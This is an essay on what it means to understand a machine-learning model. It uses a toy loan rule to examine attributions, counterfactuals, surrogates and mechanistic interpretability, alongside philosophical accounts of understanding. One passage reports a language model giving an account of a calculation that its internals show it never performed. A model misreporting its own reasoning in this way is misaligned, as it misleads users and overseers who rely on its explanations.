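# What it means for a person to understand a machine-learning model

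## Models, explanations and the things a person may want to understand

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. In supervised learning, the most common kind, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as past loans marked repaid or defaulted, or photographs of moles marked cancerous or harmless. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until its outputs match those answers well. The program can then handle new cases. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people. Engineers also train the language models behind chatbots, using text.

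People affected by a model, or responsible for one, often ask for an explanation, which is information that shows why or how the model does what it does. The person who receives it is the explainee. The usual hope is that the explainee will then understand the model, but this is hard to check.

A person may fail to understand a model either because its owner keeps its workings secret or because it is too complex for any human to comprehend. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in making this distinction. The owner can end the secrecy by publishing the workings, but if the model is too complex, even the owner cannot understand it.

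Beisbart and Räz (2022) review the philosophical literature in *Philosophy of science at sea* and trace the complexity to how models are made. Whoever writes a traditional rule-based program fully determines its predictions, whereas the creators of a learning system specify only how it learns to make them. The most successful models are deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple connected units. Scientists can know every parameter of such a network and still not understand it, because the units interact in such complicated ways that their activity is hard to match to anything a person would recognise in the data. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has a stricter notion, on which a computation is epistemically opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. Beisbart and Räz apply this notion both to the training of a network and to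 the computations that lead from an input to an output.

The makers admit this openly. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". This had not changed much by late 2026. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to look inside models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every leading AI laboratory now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing.

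### A loan rule

A very small model makes these matters easier to discuss. Suppose that a bank has fitted a rule to its records of past loans, and that the rule came out like this:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments

The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 6. But each missed payment counts 6 instead of 3 for anyone who has been in their job for less than two years.

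Two applicants each earn 40,000 and have each missed one payment. The established applicant has been in the same job for five years and scores 8 − 3 = 5, which is just too low. An income of 45,000 would have given 9 − 3 = 6 and a loan. The newcomer has been in the job for one year, scores 8 − 6 = 2, and would need to earn 60,000 to pass (12 − 6 = 6). The bank refuses both and could send them the same letter, although the established applicant would need to earn 5,000 more to get a loan and the newcomer 20,000 more.

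Real models are rarely this simple, but anyone can check whether an explanation of a rule this small is correct, and whether a person who has been given the explanation understands the rule.

### What the bank could offer as an explanation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides the ways of making a model interpretable into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post hoc explanations extract useful information from a trained model, often without showing how it works.

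It might start with feature attribution, which divides responsibility for one output among the inputs (the "features"). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the additive methods, most of which aim for contributions that sum to the model's output minus its output for some reference input. So the bank has to choose someone to compare the applicant with. If this reference person earns 50,000, has missed no payments and has five years in the job, they score 10. The established applicant scores 5 points less, with income contributing −2 and the missed payment −3. If the reference person earns 30,000 instead, they score 6. The missed payment still contributes −3, but the applicant's income now contributes +2. Both calculations are correct, although the same salary counts against the loan in one and for it in the other. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution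 method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to report the reference along with the result.

The newcomer scores 8 lower than the person on 50,000. Income accounts for 2 of that, and the other 6 comes from a missed payment and a short time in the job acting together, with no obvious way to split it. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), splits such effects using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. SHAP switches the features from the reference person's values to the applicant's, one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. The missed payment makes a difference of −3 if it is switched before job tenure and −6 if it is switched after, so it gets −4.5. Tenure gets the average of 0 and −3, which is −1.5. The two numbers correctly add up to −6, but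 they don't show that time in the job makes no difference for a person with a clean payment record.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned this score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a particular other score if those values had been different in a specified way and everything else had stayed the same. Such an explanation does not divide the score among the variables. The paper's example is also a loan, refused to an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. In the bank's case, the established applicant would have passed with an income of 45,000 and the newcomer with 60,000. Other counterfactuals are just as true. Either applicant would have passed with no missed payment, and the newcomer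 would still have failed, with a score of 5, after two years in the job. Wachter and colleagues ask in principle for the smallest change that would alter the outcome, but they add that several varied counterfactuals may help more, since it matters whether a person can make the change. An applicant cannot undo a missed payment, for example. They also present the method as a way to help people act "rather than merely understand", and the bank can provide such an explanation without disclosing how the program works internally.

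The bank could instead provide a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the real one. An obvious choice is the same rule without the clause about time in the job. This surrogate gives the right decision for everyone with at least two years in the job and for everyone with a clean record. It also correctly refuses the newcomer, who scores 5 on it. It goes wrong for recent starters with one missed payment who earn at least 45,000 but less than 60,000. A newcomer who trusted it might therefore work for a rise to 45,000, apply again, and be refused again. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter liken simplified models to a "do it yourself kit" because the holder can answer what-if questions without outside help. Even a false account can be useful in this way. Lundberg and Lee go further and treat every explanation of a prediction as a model, which would make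 the attributions above models too.

Most people would probably prefer a written rationale, a few sentences of reasons in ordinary language. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, produced the reasons. Such reasons can sound right but have little to do with how the first model chose. A single language model can also produce an explanation that doesn't match what it did. Fortune (2025) quoted Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, on a model whose output described a calculation it had supposedly run, although the company's tools for examining the model's internals found "no evidence at all of this having occurred". In the bank's case, a letter that blamed the established applicant's refusal partly on time in the job would sound plausible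 but be wrong.

The bank could also open the program and describe its internal parts: a step that doubles the income figure, a step that counts missed payments, a switch that sets the penalty at 3 or 6, and a comparison with 6. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks in this way, by their internal computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Anthropic looks first for interpretable building blocks that the network uses in its computations, and then for the circuits through which these blocks interact. They call the blocks features, a word also used for the inputs that attribution deals with, but these features are inside the network. In Amodei's example, when a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital"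 leads to "Austin". This kind of work is harder for a network than for the loan rule, whose parts come with labels. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, a network's obvious components, such as neurons and parameters, often don't match any meaningful role, so researchers have to discover what the parts are before they can describe them.

### Four objects of understanding

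Which of these explanations is any good depends on what the person wants to understand. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes the learning algorithm, the trained model as a whole, its parts, and the single prediction. Barez and colleagues draw similar lines, with more attention to behaviour. For someone faced with the bank's rule, there are four candidates:

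- one decision (why did the newcomer get a refusal?)
- the overall behaviour (whom would the bank approve, among all the people who might apply?)
- the internal mechanism (through what steps does the program reach a score?)
- the training that produced it (why is the penalty for recent starters 6, when it might have been 3 or 10?)

A person can have one of these without the next. The established applicant may know exactly why a score of 5 was too low without knowing that the clause about time in the job exists, because the clause did not affect that applicant's result.

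A loan officer who has seen thousands of applications might know exactly how the program behaves and still be wrong about its mechanism. The program would make the same decisions whether it doubled a penalty, used two separate formulas or looked up the answer in an enormous table. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, where the mechanism matters because one model may depend on robust features while another with the same input–output behaviour depends on brittle shortcuts that fail once conditions change. Sokol and Flach, who take the distinction from Kulesza and colleagues, call knowledge of the behaviour functional understanding and knowledge of the mechanism structural understanding. In their example, most people know that flipping a light switch turns on the bulb, but far fewer could describe what happens in the circuit. Still, it would be a mistake to separate behaviour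 and mechanism too sharply. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that the search for a mechanism usually starts from some behaviour that needs explaining, and researchers test a proposed mechanism by interfering with it and observing the effect on behaviour.

A model's training is another thing a person may want to understand, separately from the model itself. Lipton cites a medical example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia gave lower risks to patients who also had asthma. Someone could find that pattern in the model, and its exact size, without learning why it was there. The hospital had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less care. The loan rule's penalty of 6 may have a similar problem.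 Perhaps recent starters with missed payments really did default more often, or perhaps the bank had lent to only a few of them and the number is due to chance.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that little about training is hidden. The network's design, its data, its objective and the rule that updates its parameters are all explicit, and researchers can record every quantity at every step. Even so, no unified theory explains why training works as well as it does. The paper attributes this to the complexity of the process rather than to missing information. With the other three objects too, a person can have access to everything and still understand little of it.

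A person may also want to use a model to understand the world, as when doctors hope to learn about melanoma from a network that detects it, but that is a separate subject.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

When people call a model transparent, they may mean any of three things, and Lipton's names for them have become standard.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A clerk can do this for the loan rule in a few seconds, without writing anything down. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude, because human cognition is so limited. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. No one can hold a linear model in mind if it has enough inputs, even though it only adds up weighted inputs,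 and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The loan rule does fairly well here too, though "3 per missed payment" misleads anyone who reads it without the clause about tenure. Lipton warns that even intuitive weights can be fragile. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, if the bank's records had not included time in the job, training would probably have produced a single penalty between 3 and 6, which would look sensible but fit neither group.

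Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data no one has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. An applicant could know the bank's rule by heart without knowing the procedure that fitted it. Someone who knows the procedure still understands only part of the training, because a method that provably converges will converge on a misleading pattern if the records contain one.

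Usage has changed a little. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps all three of Lipton's terms but uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that people can inspect the mathematical path from input to output, which has nothing to do with learning. Lipton remarks that human beings are not transparent in any of his three senses, and he advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

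All three senses are properties of models, and they take people into account only by limiting how large or strange a model may be. A bank could publish a model that is transparent in every sense, and an applicant could still understand nothing from it. Sokol and Flach therefore define explainability by its result, as a process in which someone reaches understanding by reasoning about transparent information with whatever background knowledge they have. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, see a danger in leaving that reasoning to the recipient, because people with different background knowledge may reach different explanations of the same decision from the same material.

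Suppose the bank tells the newcomer that an income of 60,000 would have been enough. This is true, and the newcomer believes it and can repeat it. But the newcomer may still not know why the figure is so high or what would happen after another year in the job, and may be unable to predict the decision on a colleague's application. The newcomer has received an explanation, but what else must be true before anyone can say that the newcomer understands?

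## How understanding differs from knowing an explanation

Most philosophers who write about understanding would accept that the newcomer may know why the bank refused without understanding why. They disagree about what the newcomer lacks, and some think it is only more knowledge.

A theory can explain a phenomenon, but understanding involves someone who understands, as de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009) point out. The bank's letter may explain a refusal even if nobody has read it.

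Understanding why means grasping why one particular thing happened, such as why the bank refused the established applicant. Objectual understanding means grasping a whole subject or system, such as the loan rule and all the decisions it leads to. Both seem to demand more than ordinary knowledge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding involves connecting one thing with another, and even someone who understands why a cup of coffee spilled connects the spill with the knee that bumped the table.

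Knowing why something happened comes closer to understanding it. A person knows why if they know a true statement of the form "this happened because of that".

Beisbart and Räz suggest that people who want interpretable models mostly seek objectual understanding, because they have several kinds of question about a model and only some of these are why-questions. A letter about one decision has a narrower purpose, but Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, shows that even one decision can raise several questions. "Why did this applicant get a refusal?" is so broad that the whole history of the decision could be relevant. "Why a refusal and not an approval?" is only about what separates the two outcomes, and a person who wants to reapply may care only about the approvals closest to their own case. If the bank tells the established applicant that there was "one missed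 payment too many", it is comparing the applicant with someone who has a clean record, and it leaves out income, which also mattered.

### The argument that an explanation is enough

The bank could defend its letter with a short argument:

1. The explanation truly states why the model acted as it did.
2. The explainee takes from it what it states, on good grounds, and so knows why the model acted as it did.
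3. Knowing why is enough for understanding why.

So the explanation gives the explainee understanding.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 fails if the bank sends a plausible rationale that has nothing to do with the program. Premise 2 fails if the applicant misreads the letter or has no reason to trust the bank. Premise 3 is a respectable claim about understanding in general. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm traces the idea behind it at least to Aristotle. He also quotes a modern version from Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote the *Mythos*), who holds that moving from knowing that something is so to understanding why takes "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes".

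### The boy and the fire chief

Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, rejects premise 3, arguing that a person can have the relevant knowledge without the understanding. The standard example comes from Pritchard's earlier work, and Grimm retells it about his own family, who come home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and believes the chief's answer that the wiring was faulty. The chief is a reliable source and uses words the boy can follow, so the boy knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

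The philosopher Alison Hills gives a similar example about morality. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because modern farms make animals suffer, and that someone believes this because a reliable authority told them. If asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, this person may have no answer. Hills thinks they know why eating meat is wrong but don't understand why.

One could reject these verdicts. Perhaps the boy is only repeating words, or believes only that whatever the chief said is true. He would then not know the cause, and premise 2 would be false. Grimm raises this possibility and leaves it open.

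Grimm's main answer is that the boy may well understand a little. A cook whose eyes water while chopping onions understands that the onions are responsible. A chemist understands more, because she knows which sulphur compounds cause the watering and can predict that another vegetable containing them would do the same. If understanding required knowing the deeper science, the cook would understand nothing, the chemist might not either without the underlying physics, and very little of what we ordinarily call understanding would count. This seems right, and it makes the boy's understanding a matter of degree. But it also weakens the bank's argument, because premise 3 would then guarantee the applicant only some understanding, possibly very little.

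### What the boy might be missing

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He treats an explanation as a set of statements with a certain structure. The person has to grasp that the statements are true and how they fit together, for instance how some of them entail the thing to be explained.

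This ties understanding closely to explanation, but it does not make premise 3 true, because Strevens thinks that grasping takes more than knowing. A person might know Newton's laws and have heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows all the parts of the explanation and knows that they entail the conclusion, but can't see how they do. Strevens concludes that this person doesn't understand Kepler's laws.

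In 2013 Strevens had no theory of grasping. His *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) equates grasping with an ability to recognise things. A person grasps a property to the extent that they can identify its instances accurately and over a wide range. Grasping an explanation largely means grasping the properties in it and the relations that hold it together. So one of the best-known defenders of the link between understanding and explanation now makes an ability central to his account.

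Kareem Khalifa's view is more favorable to the bank. Strevens describes it as much like his own, except that Khalifa takes knowing the explanation to be enough for understanding. Khalifa doesn't deny that understanding involves abilities, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them to test explanations, drop the inadequate ones and keep those with good support. A theory of explanation and a theory of knowledge would then together account for understanding too. But Khalifa probably wouldn't credit an applicant with understanding for merely reading a letter, because, as Strevens remarks, his notion of scientific knowledge is richer than the usual one.

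Hills holds that understanding an explanation requires what she calls cognitive control, in addition to accepting the explanation. A person who understands that giving to charity is right because people owe help to the very needy can work with the connection between the two claims and draw further conclusions from it, such as what follows in a similar case.

Grimm also asks for an ability, but regards it as part of knowing a cause properly. Someone who reads 293 off a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293, and may believe a teacher who adds that this is necessarily true, without seeing why the sum could not have come out differently. Similarly, the boy may accept the sentence about the wiring without seeing that, other things being equal, the house would not have burned down if the wires had been sound. If he does see this, he can begin to answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "What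 if things were different?" questions, and the more of these a person can answer, the more they understand. Grimm therefore holds that understanding is knowledge of causes, but that this knowledge consists in seeing how one thing depends on another, which a person can fail to do even while believing every relevant sentence. Pritchard calls the proposal ingenious but rejects it, and instead treats understanding as a kind of cognitive achievement.

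Henk de Regt holds that scientists need theories they can use. His test, in wording quoted by Grimm, is whether a scientist can recognise a theory's "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. Someone who passes a comparable test for the loan rule sees at once that a rise in income can never turn an approval into a refusal, and that a missed payment hurts recent starters more. Strevens objects to a related demand, that a person who understands something must be able to construct the explanation from its parts. He argues that plenty of people understand the tides though they could never have put the explanation together from gravitational physics. He considers this ability good evidence of understanding but not a requirement for it.

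Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that a person who understands something has a mental representation of it that they can manipulate, for example to draw new inferences. He later gave more weight to compactness, arguing that a person understands something better if they can generate more useful information from a smaller accurate representation. The loan rule is a good example, since one line and one exception generate every decision the bank will make.

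### The applicant who can repeat the reason

The established applicant now has the letter that gives "one missed payment too many" as the reason for the refusal. The reason is true, and the applicant has good grounds to believe it, because the bank can inspect the program and is being honest. If a friend asks why the bank refused, the applicant repeats the phrase.

The friend then asks whether the bank would have lent the money if there had been no missed payment. The applicant says yes, since that is more or less what the letter means. Asked whether the bank would have lent it at an income of 45,000, the applicant has no idea. The friend then asks about a colleague who earns 50,000, has also missed one payment, and started the job last year. The applicant can't say, and might reasonably guess that the colleague's higher income would be enough. The program would refuse the colleague, because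 10 − 6 = 4, but would approve the same person after two years in the job, because 10 − 3 = 7.

The question about 45,000 clearly bears on the applicant's own refusal, which depended on income as well as on the missed payment. The question about the colleague is harder to classify. The clause about recent starters had no effect on this applicant's score, so one could argue that it belongs to objectual understanding of the rule and that the applicant can understand the refusal without it. Hills would count a failure to answer this question against the applicant, since she asks for conclusions about similar cases. Grimm's version of the ability also includes seeing which changes would make no difference. An applicant who has never heard of the clause can't tell whether a short time in the job would have mattered. The newcomer's refusal shows that it would not have changed the decision. Someone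 who sees this understands the refusal better than someone who doesn't, though perhaps not by much.

So the applicant seems to understand a little about why the bank refused and almost nothing about the rule as a whole. Premise 3 holds only if such a limited grasp counts as "understanding".

Khalifa replies that the missing abilities are just more explanatory knowledge. The applicant can't answer the question about the colleague because the letter left out the clause about recent starters. If the bank adds it, the applicant can answer. On this view, the applicant understood only to a small degree because they knew only a small part of the explanation, so there was never a gap between knowing and understanding.

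This is a plausible account of what usually goes wrong with letters from banks. But suppose the bank sends the entire rule, and another applicant learns it by heart but still can't work out the colleague's result. This applicant isn't missing any fact about the rule. If the bank added the sentence "a recent starter with one missed payment and an income of 50,000 scores 4", the applicant would get that question right but be stuck again at 55,000. Grimm reports a similar lesson that the philosopher Paul Boghossian drew from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. A person can accept the premises of an inference without seeing how the conclusion follows from them, and adding more premises won't help them see it.

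Emily Sullivan's defence of the knowledge view might account for this applicant. According to the philosopher Morita, Sullivan holds that knowing a proposition already requires the abilities that Hills reserves for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a traffic light. People know that the light is red only if they would also have got the colour right had it been different, so even simple knowledge involves responding to changing conditions.

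The traffic light does not settle the matter, though. The applicant who recites the rule has this kind of ability, because an honest bank with a different rule would have sent a different letter, and the applicant would have believed that one instead. But the applicant can't apply the rule. Defenders of the knowledge view can insist that nobody knows a rule they can't apply, which makes premise 3 much easier to defend. But premise 2 then becomes harder to satisfy, because reading a true letter and believing it on good grounds is no longer enough for the applicant to know why. Whichever premise is rejected, the bank can't infer from a correct recital that the applicant understands.

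Some philosophers doubt that one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Linda Zagzebski argues that people have to grasp things for themselves, and Hills argues that understanding is an ability and that abilities are hard to pass on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Grimm in which someone arrives late to a meeting and says "traffic", and the other person understands immediately. This works because the listener already knows how traffic delays people. Similarly, most applicants know why a lender dislikes missed payments, so they can use that part of the bank's explanation. Very few would guess that a missed payment counts double for someone in a new job, and if the bank leaves this out, they can't work it out from what they already know.

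Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding can depend on luck. Suppose nearly every branch of the bank sends out invented reasons, and the applicant happened to use the one honest branch. Pritchard and Hills hold that a person in this position can understand why something happened but doesn't know why, because their belief could easily have been false. Grimm and Khalifa hold understanding to the same standards as knowledge. Strevens also separates the two, because he thinks the security of a belief is independent of how clearly a person sees what it is about. This dispute doesn't affect premise 3, which requires only that knowing why be enough for understanding. If Pritchard and Hills are right, an explanation could sometimes give understanding even though premise 2 is false.

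### The clerk who has memorised every output

The ability view also has a difficult case. Suppose the bank's form asks for the applicant's income (from 0 to 100,000 in steps of 5,000), the number of missed payments (from zero to five), and whether they have been in their job for less than two years. There are 21 × 6 × 2 = 252 possible applications. A clerk memorizes the decision for every one but never sees the formula or looks for a pattern.

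The clerk answers all the friend's questions immediately and correctly, so the clerk does much better than the applicant on any test of what-if questions. When asked why the bank refused the established applicant, the clerk can even give the kind of counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues recommend. Yet the clerk does not seem to understand the model, or to have much idea why it refuses anyone.

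Defenders of the knowledge view can reply that the clerk knows decisions but no explanation, and so doesn't understand. This reply is available only if a list of true counterfactuals is not an explanation. If it is one, the clerk has more explanatory knowledge than almost anyone, and the knowledge view has the same problem as the ability view.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the range of a person's predictions as a rough measure of how much they understand, but does not equate the two. Scientific understanding also requires the ability to explain, or communicate what one has understood, and the clerk can communicate little besides the list. Outside science, requiring people to put their understanding into words may be too strict. Peter Lipton describes someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to understand why planets sometimes seem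 to move backwards, but can't say why without showing the orrery. Strevens accepts that this person understands and replies that they grasp an explanation they can't articulate. A loan officer who had spent an afternoon changing the inputs to the bank's program might be in the same position. The clerk, however, seems to have no explanation to articulate.

Defenders of the ability view can reply that the clerk's abilities are narrower than they look. For a recent starter with one missed payment, the clerk knows that the bank refuses at an income of 55,000 and approves at 60,000, but does not know what it decides at 57,500. Someone who understands the rule can calculate a score of 11.5 − 6 = 5.5, which is below the pass mark of 6, so the bank refuses. If the bank raised the pass mark to 7, that person could also work out the new decisions, but the clerk would have to learn another table.

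Strevens takes this approach to a biology student who has memorised formulas for "effective population", an adjusted population size that makes a simplified model more accurate. The student gets every straightforward exercise right but doesn't know why the formulas work or why anyone needs them. Strevens allows the student some understanding, and attributes the shortfall to the countless other situations in which the student wouldn't know what to calculate. This explanation requires cases the student hasn't learned. If a model accepts only a finite number of inputs, someone who has memorised the output for each one has no such cases left to learn. The clerk could then fail only on questions about a changed model, like the one with a pass mark of 7. It is not obvious that a person must be able to answer those to understand the model as it stands.

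Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, separates explanatory and objectual understanding from pragmatic understanding, which is roughly being able to do something. Stuart requires the ability to be a skill that people learn, practise and control, like a radiologist's skill at finding tumours in X-rays. Perfect eyesight doesn't qualify, because it lets people see more without understanding more. The clerk may well have some pragmatic understanding of the bank's program, having worked hard to learn the table and using it deliberately. That would be useful at the counter, but the clerk would still lack explanatory and objectual understanding.

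Wilkenfeld's idea of compactness probably gives the best diagnosis. The clerk needs 252 separate entries to produce the decisions that the rule produces from one line and an exception. Suppose the clerk notices a pattern in the table. Applicants with at least two years in the job need an income of 30,000 if they have missed no payments, 45,000 if they have missed one and 60,000 if they have missed two. For recent starters the figures are 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000. The clerk now understands much better how the model behaves, but a test of prediction on the 252 applications would not detect the change because the clerk's answers would be the same as before. Khalifa could say that the clerk has only gained more explanatory knowledge, a general fact about how missed payments and time in the job affect the income required, and the example does not rule that out.

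## Whether an explanation must be true to give understanding

The bank's argument begins with the premise that the explanation correctly states why the model acted as it did. But many of the explanations people receive are surrogates, which compute something different from the models they imitate. Some philosophers hold that understanding is factive, meaning false beliefs about a thing cannot amount to understanding it. If they are right, someone who believes a surrogate may not understand the model at all.

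### The loan rule without its job clause

The surrogate that leaves out the clause about recent starters counts every missed payment as 3 as a result. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 70 have been in their jobs for at least two years. Of the other 30, 18 have a clean record and 12 have missed one payment. Two of these 12 earn less than 45,000, eight earn at least 45,000 but less than 60,000, and two earn 60,000 or more. The surrogate wrongly approves the eight in the middle, so it agrees with the rule on 92 of the 100.

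All the surrogate's errors fall on one small group, recent starters with a missed payment. It is wrong about two thirds of them, each time predicting approval for someone the bank refuses. The surrogate is therefore less accurate for refused applicants, who are the most likely to want an explanation. Suppose that the bank refuses 20 of the established applicants and three of the recent starters with clean records. Together with the eight applicants the surrogate gets wrong and the two low earners, that makes 33 refusals. In nearly a quarter of these cases the surrogate cannot explain the refusal, because it predicts that the applicant would get the loan.

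A surrogate can also match the model's decisions while being wrong about what would change them. The newcomer is one of the 92 cases where the two agree, yet the surrogate puts the income needed at 45,000 instead of 60,000. A recent starter with a clean record and an income of 50,000 scores 10 under both. They could infer from the surrogate that they would still get the loan after one missed payment (10 − 3 = 7), when in fact they would be refused (10 − 6 = 4).

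The surrogate works best for the established applicant. As long as this person stays in the same job, it is equivalent to the bank's rule and gives the right answer to any question about income or missed payments. But if the applicant learns that an income of 45,000 would have been enough, moves to a new employer who pays 50,000, and applies again, the bank will refuse for the same reason as in the last example.

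So a fidelity of 92 per cent means little until the developer says which questions it covers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines explanations in general as surrogates that answer a chosen set of causal questions about a system, and measures their fidelity by how far their answers differ from the system's.

### The charge of rationalisation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that "Explanations must be wrong." If a surrogate matched the model perfectly, the bank could use the surrogate and discard the model. A surrogate that is needed only to explain the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model it explains.

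This conclusion seems too strong because it depends on people not knowing where the errors are. The established applicant could safely rely on the surrogate after learning that it fails only for recent starters. The argument also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, which is what Rudin means by "explanation". The explanation "You would have got the loan with an income of 45,000" is true of the established applicant but reproduces very little of the rule.

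Rudin's second point, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different inputs. Her example is models that predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a fairly accurate surrogate could contain a rule that predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind about COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and inferred that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

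The same could happen at the bank. Suppose that 11 of the 12 recent starters with a missed payment are under 25, and that everyone else with a missed payment is 25 or older. A second surrogate doubles the penalty for people under 25 and ignores time in the job. It agrees with the rule on at least 99 of the 100 applicants, far more than the first surrogate did. But the bank's form does not ask for the applicant's age, and a refused 23-year-old who trusted this surrogate would wrongly accuse the bank of age discrimination.

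If all 12 had been under 25, the two versions would have agreed on everyone, and no study of those 100 decisions could have told them apart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would call the explanation not identifiable, meaning that incompatible explanations do equally well on the chosen questions. A new question would separate them, such as what the bank decides about a 40-year-old recent starter who has missed a payment and earns 50,000.

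Rudin would call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. Babic and colleagues, who write about medical AI, go further and call them rationalisations. They argue that a surrogate's reasons need not be the model's, and that surrogates give people a false impression of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding".

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives what he considers the best version of the charge against surrogates. The argument is that surrogates compute a different function from the original model and reproduce its outputs imperfectly, and that an explanation with both defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects but denies that this shows they fail to provide understanding, because scientific models often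 have the same defects and people plainly learn from those models.

His first example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The model behind it treats the molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract each other, though no such molecules exist. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the interactions and is more accurate, but a student who learns only the simple law still understands gases better than before.

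The second example departs much further from the facts. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that has not. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove complications from inheritance and limited resources, which would otherwise obscure the effect of reciprocity.

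Falsehoods of this kind are called idealisations. Fleisher offers three signs for telling them from plain mistakes. An idealisation makes the model simple enough to follow. It shows what makes no difference, as the gas law does by setting the interactions between molecules to zero. It also makes one pattern easier to see by suppressing others. These signs are not conclusive, since Fleisher concedes that anyone can write down a simple and obviously false model. He counts them as evidence only if the model also predicts well and has the other virtues that scientists look for.

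He then looks for the three signs in LIME, a widely used method that builds a small surrogate around a single decision. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by changing an applicant's salary or greying out parts of a photograph, and runs the original model on all of them. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The resulting explanation is simple, flags unimportant parts of a photograph by greying them out, and concentrates on small changes, which an applicant is most likely to be able to make. So LIME's departures from the original model look like idealisations, and the charge of rationalisation fails as a matter of principle.

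Fleisher also reports a case in which people learned something true and important from LIME, even though its linear model was a false description of how a classifier worked. The classifier seemed good at distinguishing wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background, which happened to appear with the wolves in its training photographs.

Fleisher allows that successful uses of current explanation methods may be rare. LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most for the same decision, and an adversary can fool some of these methods. He also holds that when a bank owes an applicant a justification, it must give the reason that actually drove the decision.

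### What an idealisation may leave out

The surrogate without the job clause is simpler than the rule, but whether it has the other two signs depends on who is reading it. The established applicant can correctly infer from the missing clause that time in the job made no difference to their result. But for the eight recent starters whom the surrogate wrongly approves, it leaves out the clause that decided the outcome.

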